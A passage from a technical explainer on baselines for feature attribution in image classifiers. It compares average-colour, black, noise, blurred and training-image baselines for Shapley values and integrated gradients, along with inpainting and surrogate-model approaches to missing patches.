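The difference p − b equals (p − μ) + (μ − b). When this sum is squared and averaged over the pixels, the first square gives σ², and the second is the same for every pixel. The cross term, 2(p − μ)(μ − b), averages to zero because deviations from the mean cancel out. Only (μ − b)² depends on b, and it is smallest when b = μ. Doing this for each channel gives the average colour.

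If the usual ImageNet constants describe the data exactly, σ² is 1 in normalised units, and the mean squared change over the three channels is 1.00 for the average colour, 1.07 for half grey, 4.96 for black and 6.98 for white.

The average colour is the closest baseline by squared distance only among single colours. The mean image is at least as close, because its value can vary by position. Squared distance between pixels is also a poor guide to how a network will respond, since a grey rectangle is fairly close to most photographs by this measure but looks like none of them. If absolute distance replaces squared distance, the closest single colour is the median, which can differ from the average.

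### In a linear model, the mean can replace the whole dataset

Consider a linear model, f(x) = a + Σ wᵢxᵢ. Adding feature i to a coalition changes its value from x′ᵢ to xᵢ and changes the output by wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), whichever other features are present. The average over all orders is therefore the same amount:

$$\phi_i=w_i\,(x_i-x'_i)$$

Now suppose that the absent features take their values from every training image in turn, and that v(S) is the average output. The average output of a linear model is its output on the average input, so feature i gets

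$$\phi_i=w_i\,(x_i-\mu_i)$$

where μᵢ is the feature's own mean. A single baseline with each feature at its mean therefore gives exactly the same attributions as an average over the whole dataset. Lundberg and Lee state this formula, and Chen and colleagues offer the equivalence as a reason why the mean may be a good baseline for linear models. (Lundberg and Lee give the starting value as the constant a, but for the attributions to add up to f(x) it has to be the output on the mean input, a + Σ wᵢμᵢ.)

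Strictly, this baseline is the mean image. The argument applies to the average colour only when the mean image is nearly that colour throughout, as it is for large collections of varied photographs.

If the replacement values come from training images picked without regard to the visible pixels, the result holds even when features are correlated. It also holds when the values have to be likely given the visible pixels, as in Lundberg and Lee's definition of SHAP values, provided the features are independent. Lundberg and Lee derive the mean baseline from that definition by assuming first that features are independent and then that the model is linear. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly correlated, so the first assumption fails.

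The second also fails. The edge detector from the three-patch example computes f = max(0, x₁ − x₂). If each of its two patches is independently white (2) or black (−2) with equal probability in the training images, the average image is (0, 0), and the detector's output on it is 0. But its outputs on the four possible images are 4, 0, 0 and 0, so its average output is 1.

For an image with a white first patch and a black second patch, the average baseline gives 2 to each patch. If the absent patches are instead filled in from training images, the output starts at 1, rises to 2 when either patch is restored, and reaches 4 when both are, so each patch gets 1.5. The average baseline compares the image with one that has no contrast, which never occurs in the training data.

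An average-colour image and the whole dataset can still give similar baseline scores when a classifier has many classes. If 1,000 classes are equally common and the model's probabilities match the real frequencies, the average probability of each class is 0.001. If the average-colour image scores near zero, the attributions then add up to almost the same total with either baseline, although that total can be divided very differently among the pixels.

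Ancona and colleagues prove that, with a zero baseline, five attribution methods, including integrated gradients and the occlusion of one feature at a time, give identical scores on any linear model. Comparing the five methods' scores is therefore a way to see how far a network is from linear. The methods agreed on a shallow network that classified film reviews, which suggests that it was close to linear, but disagreed on Inception V3, a large image classifier.

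### Zero removes a pixel from the first layer's sums

After normalisation, the average colour is zero. Each unit in a network's first layer multiplies its inputs by weights, then adds up the products and a constant called the bias. An input of zero adds nothing to this sum, so setting a pixel to zero has the same effect on the unit as removing its connection to that pixel. Zero is the only fixed value for which this is true whatever the weights are.

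Convolutional networks also tend to receive zeros during training for places where there is no image. Their filters cover small squares of pixels, and at the edges of the image part of the square hangs over the border. Most networks pad that part with zeros. This supports a zero baseline only modestly, because the padding is a thin frame and a baseline can cover the whole image.

Ancona and colleagues point out that an all-zero input gives every class a score of exactly zero if the network has no biases and its activation functions, which transform each unit's sum, turn 0 into 0. The widely used ReLU and tanh both do this, so every layer passes on only zeros. Real networks usually have biases, but Ancona and colleagues say that the output is often still near zero. They describe zero as the canonical choice and call it "reasonable, although arbitrary".

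Their caution is justified. Some activation functions don't turn 0 into 0; softplus turns it into about 0.69. Many networks without explicit biases use batch normalisation, which shifts the values between layers as a bias would. Vision transformers add a code for each patch's position, so later layers still receive a signal that a patch of zeros is there.

The argument also supports whichever colour is stored as zero, which is not always the average. Ancona and colleagues scaled their pixel values to between −1 and 1, so zero was mid-grey. For handwritten digits, their baseline was halfway between the ink and the background.

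### One baseline is cheap and repeatable

With a fixed baseline, adding 196 patches one at a time takes 197 runs of the model for each order. Averaging the output over 100 replacement images for every coalition raises this to 19,700 runs. Drawing one new replacement image per order keeps the number at 197 but adds noise to the estimate.

Attributions that use a fixed colour are also easy to reproduce. Two people with the same model, photograph, features and colour estimate the same Shapley values, and their results differ only because they sample different orders. Methods that generate plausible content need a second model, with its own training data and errors, which anyone repeating the work also needs.

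Chen and colleagues point out that a coalition's value can be computed exactly for Baseline Shapley but not for the alternatives they compare. Even so, they generally prefer to draw values for absent features from the data, because a single baseline is hard to justify. For images, they find grey, black and blurred baselines somewhat unsatisfying, but accept them as "simple, yet tractable" alternatives when each run of the model takes a lot of computation.

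Baseline Shapley also keeps the dummy property, which Shapley values based on conditional expectations can lose. Sundararajan and Najmi illustrate this with a model whose output is y² and does not depend on a second feature, x. In their data, (x, y) is nearly always (1, 1) or (1, 2), equally often, and very rarely (5, 5). The average output is therefore about 2.5, while the output at (5, 5) is 25. Because x is 5 only when y is 5, the expected output rises to 25 once either feature is known to be 5. The conditional method therefore splits the rise of 22.5 equally and gives 11.25 to x, whereas Baseline Shapley gives x zero for any baseline.

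They found the same effect in a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of the ten available features, where the conditional method gave non-zero attributions to the seven unused ones. Photographs should be prone to it too, since nearby pixels predict each other well.

An average over many baselines also keeps the dummy property if the baselines are chosen without regard to the visible pixels, so this advantage is not unique to a single colour. Some users also want correlated features to share credit, for instance to find out whether a model relies on a protected characteristic through other features.

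### Average colour or black

Integrated gradients scores each pixel by multiplying its change from the baseline by the average slope. With a black baseline, this change runs from 0 for a black pixel to 4.37 for a white one in the normalised red channel, so if two pixels have the same average slope, the brighter one gets the larger score. With the average colour as the baseline, the change runs from −2.12 for black to 2.25 for white, so dark and bright pixels have nearly equal chances of a large score.

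*SmoothGrad* (2017), a paper on reducing noise in attribution maps, describes an extreme case. If black is stored as 0, methods that multiply the gradient by the pixel's value will never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier correctly recognises the ball. With the average colour as the baseline, both the ball and the background can receive scores. However, any single-colour baseline misses objects of its own colour, so the average colour misses mid-grey objects.

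The average also tends to change the picture less abruptly. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* searches for the smallest region whose deletion lowers the classifier's score. It reports that constant colours and noise create sharp contrasts more easily than blurring does, and that networks can react to these contrasts. In one example with a constant colour, the search produced unnatural shapes in the sky instead of deleting the pole it was supposed to find. A patch of average colour can still have sharp edges, but its mean squared difference from a random ImageNet pixel is a fifth of black's, by the least-squares calculation.

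For ordinary photographs, the average colour is a better default than black. Black is often better when the background is black and the objects are bright. In an MNIST digit, for example, replacing the white ink with black erases it, and an all-black image contains no digit. Replacing the ink with mid-grey leaves a visible stroke.

The closest-colour argument is also weak for digits. If 13% of the pixels are pure white and the rest pure black, the mean squared change on a scale from 0 to 1 is 0.113 for the average colour, only slightly less than the 0.130 for black. The mean absolute change is 0.226 for the average colour but 0.130 for black, which is the median.

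Even for digits, a black baseline can miss useful evidence. The empty middle of a handwritten 0 helps distinguish it from other digits, but with a black baseline those pixels don't change, so they get no credit. Ancona and colleagues found an example in which integrated gradients with a half-grey baseline gave high scores to the empty middle. Black therefore works for finding which strokes support the prediction, but grey is more useful if the gaps matter too.

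The same reasoning applies to fluorescence microscopy and astronomy, where bright cells or stars appear against a dark field. In these images, black usually means that nothing is there, as Sundararajan, Taly and Yan assumed for photographs.

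## The case for averaging over many baselines

As the three-patch example shows, the main objection to a single baseline colour is that a pixel of that colour gets an attribution of exactly zero, however much the model relies on the pixel.

The proof takes one line for each method:

- Baseline Shapley: if xᵢ = x′ᵢ, adding i to a coalition S leaves the picture unchanged, so v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) = 0 for every S, and the Shapley value is an average of zeros.
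- Integrated gradients: the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero, so the attribution is zero whatever the slopes are.

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* illustrates the problem with a photograph of a killer whale. Inception V4, an ImageNet classifier, recognises the whale, but integrated gradients with a black baseline doesn't highlight the black parts of its body. *XRAI* (Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2019), a paper on scoring whole regions of an image, shows a black beetle whose centre gets no credit while bright background pixels do.

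The average colour has the same fault. For example, a model that detects mid grey in the third patch, g = max(0, 1 − |x₃|), outputs 1 on the three-patch image with values 2, −2 and 0. With the average baseline (0, 0, 0), restoring patch 3 doesn't change the output, so the patch gets an attribution of 0. With the black baseline, restoring it raises the output from 0 to 1, so it gets 1.

Few pixels in a photograph match the average colour exactly in all three channels, but pixels close to the average also get reduced scores. If the average slopes are equal, integrated gradients gives a white pixel's red value 13 times the score of a red value 10 steps above the average on the 0 to 255 scale.

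### Should a "missing" colour get credit?

Defenders of a single baseline can reply that this effect is intended, because the baseline marks what counts as missing and a missing feature shouldn't come out as important. Sturmfels and his co-authors grant that this is central to the definition of a baseline, and that the inventors of integrated gradients acknowledged the effect.

The reply holds where the baseline colour means that nothing is there, as black does in much fluorescence microscopy. It is much weaker for an elephant, whose grey skin is part of the evidence. A defender could point out that the average baseline fails the usual check on the grey detector, because the model outputs 1 on it rather than something near zero. But a small change to the model gets round the check. Let

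$$h=\max(0,\,1-|x_3|)\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}\max(0,\,x_1)$$

This model detects images in which patch 1 is white and patch 3 is mid-grey. It outputs 1 on the image and 0 on the average baseline, so the baseline passes. Patch 1 still gets all the credit and patch 3 gets none, even though turning patch 3 black or white would reduce the output to 0.

The zero is the correct answer to the narrower question of how much the output changed because patch 3 moved away from grey. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) considers it an advantage of an explicit baseline that it makes the question clear. The paper applies integrated gradients to the Lorenz-63 system, a three-variable model of convection, with the system's mean state as the baseline. All three variables then show little importance near the centre of the system's range, as anyone who knows the baseline would expect. Someone looking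 at a heat map of a whale is more likely to conclude that the model ignores black skin than to consider the baseline.

### Baselines that vary across the image

Sturmfels and his co-authors consider four replacements for a constant colour.

The maximum-distance baseline moves each value to whichever end of the valid range is farther away, so dark pixels become white and bright ones black. Every value changes by at least half the range, which removes the colour-blindness. But the result is a high-contrast negative of the photograph, which keeps so much of the original that it hardly represents missing information. A classifier might still recognise the outlines.

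Using a blurred copy as the baseline treats missing information as missing detail, which matches people's intuition about an unclear picture. But a pixel that resembles its neighbours hardly changes when the picture is blurred, so it gets little credit. The middle of a large black flank would still score close to zero, as would the middle of a white or grey one. Blurring therefore undervalues smooth areas of any colour, whereas a single-colour baseline undervalues areas close to its own colour.

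A uniform noise baseline sets each pixel to a random value from the valid range. With a single draw, some pixels get low scores by accident because their random values are close to their real ones. For a pixel with a mid-range value, there is a 10% chance that the random value falls within 5% of the range on either side of the real one. Noise is also no more realistic than a flat colour. Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020) argue in *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* that black images and uniform noise are both outliers for a trained network.

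A Gaussian baseline adds random deviations to the photograph, on the assumption that a missing value is probably near the real one. The user has to choose their size. Small deviations leave the subject recognisable, while very large ones, cut off at the ends of the valid range, approach uniform noise.

Averaging over many draws removes the accidental gaps, but with Gaussian noise centred on the photograph, it also gives every pixel in a linear model an attribution of zero. A pixel's attribution in such a model is its weight times its average change from the baseline, and these changes average out to zero if no values are clipped. Any nonzero attributions therefore come from the model's nonlinearity. The same is true of Goh and colleagues' SmoothTaylor, which also averages over noisy copies of the image.

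Goh and colleagues tested how much averaging over uniform noise baselines helps integrated gradients on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They measured the area under the curve of the model's output as they replaced the highest-scored regions with uniform noise, where lower is better. On DenseNet121, a convolutional network, the area was 23.63 with a black baseline, 21.51 with one noise baseline and 21.54 with five. The improvement came from switching to noise, and the extra draws only made the maps smoother. The test may favour noise baselines because it fills the deleted regions with the same kind of noise.

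### Black and white together

Kapishnikov and colleagues have two objections to random baselines. The maps change from run to run, and pixels that happen to lie far from the random values get extra weight, which can create spurious patterns. They use two fixed baselines instead, one black and one white. For a pixel of intensity p between 0 and 1, the distances to the two baselines always add up to the same amount:

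$$|p-0|+|p-1|=1$$

They conclude that every pixel has an equal chance of contributing. This is true of the distances from the two baselines, but the attributions also have signs. A mid-grey pixel changes by +½ from black and by −½ from white, so if the average slope is the same on both fades, the two contributions cancel. In a linear model with weight w, averaging the two attributions gives w(p − ½), which is the attribution for a half-grey baseline. The pair therefore removes colour-blindness only where the model is non-linear, as with the grey detector g, where both baselines give patch 3 the full attribution of 1.

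On photographs, the pair of baselines did better than black alone. Kapishnikov and colleagues started with a blurred photograph, sharpened its highest-scored areas first, and measured how quickly the class score recovered. On a ResNet50 network, the area under this curve was 0.515 for black, 0.575 for the pair and 0.623 for four random baselines. On Inception, the figures were 0.530, 0.601 and 0.595, in the same order. Two baselines also take half as much computation as four.

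### Averaging over training images

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, take the baselines from the training set. If a pixel's value is unknown, they assume it could be any value that the pixel has in the training images. Their method, expected gradients, averages integrated gradients over baselines x′ drawn from the distribution D of those images:

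$$\mathrm{EG}_i=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D}\left[(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha\right]$$

An integral from 0 to 1 is the same as an average over a uniformly random α, so the two averages merge into one:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D,\;\alpha\sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

The average attribution over baselines can be estimated by averaging random samples. For each sample, a random training image is blended with the photograph using a random weight α, and the gradient at the blend is multiplied by the difference between the two images. Each sample takes one gradient calculation, whereas a full 50-step integral for each of 100 baselines would take 5,000. Erion and colleagues wanted a method fast enough to use during training, where they penalised networks for attributions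 that varied sharply between neighbouring pixels. One sample per image at each training step was enough, because the errors averaged out over many steps.

The Shapley counterpart, which Sundararajan and Najmi call Random Baseline Shapley, uses the model's average output as the value of a coalition:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D}\left[f\bigl(x_S;\,x'_{N\setminus S}\bigr)\right]$$

The Shapley formula only adds and subtracts values of v, so averaging v over many baselines gives the average of the Baseline Shapley attributions for those baselines. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest this averaging when no single baseline is compelling.

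For either method, averaging the completeness equation over the baselines gives

$$\sum_i\phi_i=f(x)-\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D}\left[f(x')\right]$$

The starting point is now the model's average output on real images rather than its output on an artificial one. This average need not be near zero. If a confident classifier separates cats from dogs and both are equally common, its average output for "cat" is about 0.5, so the pixel attributions for a clear photograph of a cat sum to only about 0.5.

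A black pixel on the whale now gets a chance of credit from every training image that isn't black at that position. The effect is easy to calculate for the model h, which needs a white first patch and a grey third one. Suppose that each patch in the training images is independently black, average or white with equal probability. The Shapley values are:

| Baseline | Output on the baseline | Patch 1 (white) | Patch 3 (grey) |
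|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Black | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| White | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Mean of black and white | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Training images | 1/9 (average) | 4/9 | 4/9 |

Averaging over the black and white baselines gives patch 1 too little credit, because a white patch gets no credit under the white baseline. Averaging over the training images gives the two patches equal credit, which makes sense for a model that needs both. The black baseline alone also gives them equal credit, because neither patch happens to be black.

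Even when attributions are averaged over training images as baselines, a pixel at its mean value still gets zero attribution in a linear model. That is hard to object to, since such a pixel adds exactly as much to the output as it does on average.

Sturmfels et al. ask whether averaging only postpones the problem of choosing a baseline, since the user now has to choose a distribution instead of an image. The training set is a natural choice but not the only sensible one. Someone who wants to know why a model classified an image as "wolf" rather than "husky" might draw the baselines from photographs of huskies, which would give different attributions.

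The mixtures are also unrealistic, although each baseline is a real photograph. Random Baseline Shapley may put scattered pixels from a kitchen into a picture of a whale, and expected gradients runs the network on blends of the two images. To avoid this, the replacement pixels must depend on the visible ones.

### Slower convergence and highlighted backgrounds

With 500 samples for each method, Sturmfels and his co-authors found that expected gradients was further from satisfying completeness than integrated gradients. The error of a random average shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many samples. Sturmfels and his co-authors leave it to the user to decide whether avoiding blindness to the baseline's colour is worth the larger error or the extra samples.

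Yang, Akhtar and colleagues reported in *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) that expected gradients often overrates irrelevant background. A likely reason is that the background of a photograph differs from a random training image about as much as the object does, so the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is large almost everywhere and makes even small, noisy slopes visible in the map.

Their evidence for this complaint is a set of example maps, but judging by eye which pixels are irrelevant to a model is risky. Sturmfels and his co-authors show this with a digit classifier trained on images altered so that the brightness of the top-left corner revealed the answer. Expected gradients highlighted the corner, which the network did rely on. A simple edge detector produced a more sensible-looking map of the digit but missed the corner.

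In tests by Yang and colleagues on 50,000 ImageNet photographs, expected gradients did better than integrated gradients with a black baseline. On ResNet-34, the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better, was 0.259 for expected gradients and 0.425 for integrated gradients. Their own method, which draws baselines from training images with similar model outputs, scored 0.257. Its lead over expected gradients was clearer when they inserted the highest-scored pixels instead of deleting them (0.547 against 0.526, where higher is better), and it needed fewer samples. The background problem may therefore be real, but it doesn't make a single black baseline the better choice.

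### Averaging without training images

Other methods build a set of baselines from the photograph itself. In *A New Baseline Assumption of Integated Gradients Based on Shaply value*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023) start with a default image, copy random patches of the photograph into it, and average integrated gradients over many of these mixtures. One of their arguments against a single baseline is that the function x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6 is zero at 1, 2 and 3, so a near-zero output doesn't determine the baseline. But this function has only one feature, so completeness gives that feature the same attribution for all three baselines. The choice among such baselines affects attributions only when there are several features, as in the table above.

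Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, choose baselines at random points on the straight line from an initial baseline to the image. A baseline at fraction s of the way uses only the slopes between s and 1. If s is uniformly random, a fraction α of the baselines lie before the point α, so the average is

$$(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\alpha\,\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

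This takes no more computation than ordinary integrated gradients and needs no random draws. Kamalov and colleagues prove that if the slopes contain independent noise, the variance of the attributions falls to a third.

But the weighting also shrinks the attributions. If the slope is constant, the attribution halves while the standard deviation of the noise falls only to 58% of its former size, so the noise is about 15% larger relative to the attribution. The attributions now sum to f(x) minus the average output along the line. For a classifier whose score rises early in the fade and then levels off, this sum is small. The experiments use three simple functions of three variables, so they don't show how the method performs on images.

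Neither method fixes colour-blindness. In every mixture that Liu and colleagues create, a pixel has either its real value or its default value. If the two are equal, the pixel never changes and its attribution is zero. The formula for path-sampled integrated gradients keeps the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so it also gives zero attribution to a pixel that equals its baseline.

Two other papers from 2026 keep a single baseline but use it differently. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) changes the path from the baseline to the image. On 500 ImageNet photographs, the method's score on a combined insertion and deletion test varied by 0.032 across zero, mean and blurred baselines, compared with 0.147 for integrated gradients. The choice of baseline therefore matters less on that test, but this doesn't show that the attributions are correct.

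*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) removes the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ. At each step of the fade, its method divides the change in output among all the features, with larger shares for those with steeper slopes. A pixel in the baseline's colour can then get credit, but a pixel that the model never uses can too, because even a feature with a slope of zero gets a positive share. For the model h with an average baseline and the paper's usual settings, the three patches get about 0.35, 0.32 and 0.32 (the slope for patch 3 counts as zero at the detector's peak). The method violates the dummy property, since the unused second patch scores as much as the grey third patch.

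## The case for filling gaps with plausible content

Replacing part of an image with a flat colour, noise or pixels from another photograph produces an image that no camera would take. Ordinary training sets contain no photographs with grey or black holes, so Baseline Shapley's coalitions are off-distribution, and the model was never trained on how to respond to them. If the class score falls when a patch is replaced with grey, the cause may be the loss of the patch's original content or the presence of the grey square.

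Integrated gradients has less of this problem, because fading from a flat baseline lowers the contrast of the whole picture without adding edges. Shapley coalitions add many edges when they replace missing patches with flat colour. A 224 × 224 photograph cut into 16 × 16 patches has 364 borders between neighbouring patches. When a random half of the patches are present, about 183 of those borders have real content on one side and flat colour on the other. If every colour value is a separate feature, the result looks more like coloured static.

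### How holes change a classifier's predictions

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, measured how missing patches affect image models. They removed 16 × 16 patches step by step from 10,000 ImageNet photographs, painting them black for ResNet-50 and deleting them from the input for ViT-S, a vision transformer of roughly similar size.

In one example, ResNet-50 changed its prediction for a photograph of a flatworm to "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which patches were missing, while the transformer predicted "flatworm" or "sea slug". Across the whole set, with half of each image removed, ResNet-50's predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, while the transformer's stayed spread over the classes about as evenly as before. ResNet-50's predictions also changed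 quickly when the least salient patches were removed first, so lost evidence can't be the main reason for the changes.

Once a quarter of the image was missing, most of ResNet-50's changed predictions had little to do with the original class. Shapley values rely mainly on images with even more missing. Each ordering adds the patches one at a time and so passes through every coalition size once, which means that with 196 patches, 147 of the 197 runs have more than a quarter of the image missing. In the extreme case, where the class score depended only on how many patches were present, every patch would get the same attribution regardless of what it showed.

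Jain and colleagues repeated the test with ImageNet's mean colour, a random colour for each image and a random colour for each pixel, and the results closely matched those for black. Filling patches with the average colour still leaves a grid of squares, even though the average may be the closest single colour to the training images. Blurring the patches reduced the bias, though a person could still roughly make out the subject of a fully blurred photograph. Very large patches also reduced it. The largest they tried, 56 × 56 pixels, divide the image into a 4 × 4 grid, which is coarse enough to calculate Shapley values exactly.

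The same pattern appeared in ResNet-18, VGG-16 and Inception V3. All of the networks were trained with only random crops and flips. Many later training recipes also erase rectangles or paste in pieces of other photographs, which should make holes less disruptive, so the bias may be smaller in newer convolutional networks. A retraining experiment in the same study is consistent with this, since ResNet-50 kept its original predictions far more often after training with half the patches blacked out at random.

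The bias also affected the attributions. Jain and colleagues ran LIME, which hides parts of the image as Shapley methods do, with eight different filling colours and compared the top-ranked patches for each pair of colours. For ResNet-50, the rankings agreed hardly better than random ones. They then removed the top-ranked patches and counted how often the prediction changed. Removing patches in LIME's order changed ResNet-50's predictions about as fast as removing them in random order, but changed the transformer's predictions clearly faster than random removal did.

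The comparison between colours used LIME, not Baseline Shapley, and its eight colours were extremes such as black, white and pure red, so it did not test grey directly. But Baseline Shapley runs the model on the same kind of patchwork, and the tests with the mean colour give no reason to expect grey to be safe.

### Leaving patches out of a vision transformer

Unlike a convolutional network, a vision transformer can run on part of an image. It turns each patch of the image into a token, a list of numbers with a label for the patch's position. Its attention layers update each token with a weighted average over all the tokens. This average works with any number of tokens, so we can delete some and run the model on the rest.

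The usual way to do this is to mask the attention. Before the layer turns its raw scores into weights, the software gives the missing patches a very large negative score, so their weights become zero and the weights of the visible patches still add up to 1. The method uses no stand-in colour, so it can't miss a patch whose colour happens to match one. Removing a grey patch of elephant skin changes the input as much as removing a white one.

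Black patches disturbed the transformer less than they did ResNet-50, and deleting the patches disturbed it even less. Jain and colleagues concluded that transformers don't need retraining to handle missing patches, because a transformer retrained with patches missing behaved much like the original.

In *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, Covert, Kim and Lee (2022) removed random patches and measured how far the class probabilities moved from those for the full image. With less than 25% of the patches missing, most methods worked well, including replacing patches with zeros. With more missing, the probabilities began to diverge from the full-image values for every method that used the original model, including attention masking. Some divergence is unavoidable because removing patches removes evidence, but models with extra training on incomplete images diverged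 less.

The two findings are compatible. Jain and colleagues mainly looked at the top class, which can stay the same while its probability falls a long way. Shapley values divide up the score, so the probability matters more here.

### Averaging over likely content

Another remedy leaves the model alone and changes the filling. Lundberg and Lee's original definition of SHAP values sets the value of a coalition to the expected output given the visible pixels:

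$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\,\big|\,X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

Here X is a random image from the same source as the training images, and the average is over images that match the photograph on the pixels in S. If the visible part shows a dog's body, the filling is usually a dog's head, so the model runs on pictures of whole dogs.

A toy example with two grey-scale patches shows what this changes. Suppose that in every real image the two patches have the same brightness, and that white (2) and black (−2) are equally common. One model uses only the first patch, f = max(0, x₁). A second model adds a term for contrast, f = max(0, x₁) + 10 · max(0, x₁ − x₂). This term is zero when the patches match, so the two models agree on every real image. For an image with two white patches, both output 2. The table gives the Shapley values of patches 1 and 2.

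| Filling for absent patches | Model without the extra term | Model with the extra term |
|---|---|---|
| Average colour | 2, 0 | 12, −10 |
| Random training images | 1, 0 | 11, −10 |
| Likely content given the visible patch | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |

With the average colour, restoring patch 1 alone puts white next to grey. The second model's output jumps to 22, and the attributions mostly describe its response to a picture that doesn't exist. Filling the gap from random training images doesn't help, because this can put white next to black. Filling it with likely content avoids the problem, because if one patch is white, so is the other, and the model runs only on real images. The last two rows sum to 1 instead of 2 because the average output on real images is 1.

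The average is hard to compute for photographs. One method is to search the training set for images that match the visible pixels exactly. Sundararajan and Najmi show that this kind of matching gives every feature the same score when each feature's value is unique to the input. Matching on any one feature then leaves only the input itself, so the first feature in each order gets all the credit, and averaging over all orders makes the scores equal. Two photographs almost never share an identical 16 × 16 patch, so this method would produce a uniform map for practically any photograph and any model.

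Accepting near matches requires choosing a tolerance, and Sundararajan and Najmi found that the attributions on their diabetes data changed with that choice. Chen and colleagues add that close matches remain scarce when many features are visible. They consider two other approaches more promising. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues proposed both in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold* (2020). One trains a generative model to produce the missing content, and the other trains a second model, which accepts incomplete images, to stand in for the classifier.

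### Inpainting the holes

With a generative model, the calculation for one coalition has four steps:

1. Hide the absent patches.
2. Have the generative model paint several different fillings that fit the visible ones.
3. Run the classifier on each completed picture.
4. Average the class scores.

The fillings need to vary. If the visible patches fit a wolf and a husky equally well, a single filling shows one or the other, but the expected score lies between the scores for the two. The inpainting options in the SHAP package produce only one filling per coalition.

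Schut and colleagues suggest using diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise in many small steps, but leave this to future work. This would take a lot of computation. With 196 patches and 10 fillings per coalition, one ordering of the patches needs 1,960 generated pictures. At 50 steps per picture, that is 98,000 runs of the diffusion model, and a good estimate needs many orderings.

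The generative model may also be inaccurate, and Chen and colleagues point out that it is difficult to check on the exponential number of possible coalitions. If it generates huskies too rarely, the attributions will reflect that error as well as the classifier's behaviour. But the generative model doesn't depend on the classifier, so one good model for a dataset would work for every classifier trained on it.

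Inpainting also changes what a high attribution score means. If someone hides a car's wheel and leaves the rest visible, the generative model will paint another wheel, and the class score will hardly change. The wheel gets credit mainly in orders where it is added early, before the visible patches are enough to identify the car.

### Teaching a model what "missing" means

A stand-in model, usually called a surrogate, avoids generating pictures. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, use one by default. Training takes a photograph, hides a random set of features, and adjusts the surrogate until its output on the incomplete version is close to the original classifier's output on the complete one. The loss for a surrogate g is

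$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\Bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(f(x)\,\|\,g(x_S)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

where D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of class probabilities is from another.

Many different photographs can share the same visible part, and the surrogate must give the same output for all of them. Suppose two equally likely photographs look identical outside the hole, and the classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 for one and 0.3 for the other. The loss is smallest when the surrogate outputs the average, 0.6. Covert and colleagues prove that, in general, a perfectly trained surrogate outputs exactly the conditional expectation in the definition above. It needs only one run per coalition, with no fillings to average. Real surrogates only approximate this expectation, but according to Chen and colleagues, Frye's group found them more accurate in practice than a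 generative model.

The surrogate still needs some number in the empty positions. Jethani and colleagues use a mask value that real data can't contain. Covert and colleagues fine-tuned transformers on incomplete images in two ways, one using attention masking and the other setting missing patches to zero. The two performed about equally well, and better than every method without fine-tuning on incomplete images.

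A plain zero had failed on the original model once many patches were missing, but it worked after training. A patch of zeros always produces the same token, apart from the position label, and the original model was not trained to treat that token as anything but a flat patch. During the extra training, patches are removed at random, so the colour and position of the holes give no clue to the class. The surrogate reduces its loss by learning to ignore them and rely on the visible patches. Training therefore makes zero mean "unknown", whether or not grey is a neutral colour.

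The marker must still be distinguishable from real content. A missing 16 × 16 patch filled with zeros after normalisation has 768 zeros, which represent the average colour, and hardly any real patch is exactly that colour throughout. Black would be riskier for X-rays, which often have solid black borders. Zero is also a poor marker when each colour value is a separate feature. With the usual ImageNet constants, a real red value of 124 normalises to 0.006, which a network can hardly distinguish from a missing value.

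Jethani et al. and Covert et al. each train another network, the explainer, to estimate the surrogate's Shapley values in a single run. For ImageNette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, training the explainer took about 19 hours on two graphics cards. Its estimates were as accurate as those from kernel SHAP with roughly 120,000 model runs per image.

Covert and colleagues also compared areas under deletion curves, where lower is better. On ImageNette, their method scored 0.691, integrated gradients 0.930 and a random ranking 0.951. On X-rays of bones and joints, the scores were 0.307, 0.796 and 0.847. This test uses the same fine-tuned classifier that defines their Shapley values, which favours their method. They therefore used a separately trained model to repeat a related test, which tracked accuracy as important patches were removed, and their method still did best.

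Fan, Yang and Ma (2026), in *Enhancing Interpretability for Vision Models via Shapley Value Optimization*, object that such attributions explain the surrogate rather than the model in use. They instead build the estimation into the classifier. Their network gives each of 196 patches a score for every class, and the class score is the sum over the patches. During training, the network also processes a copy of each image with random patches missing. A penalty measures the difference between the copy's class score and the sum of the scores that its visible patches received in the full image. The random sets of patches follow the weighting under which Shapley values are the best additive fit, so the patch scores move towards Shapley values as the penalty falls.

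Fan and colleagues remove the missing patches when the model is a transformer. For ResNet-50, they set the missing patches to zero and add up scores only from the visible positions. When nothing is visible, the starting score is 0 by construction, so they don't need a baseline image that produces that score.

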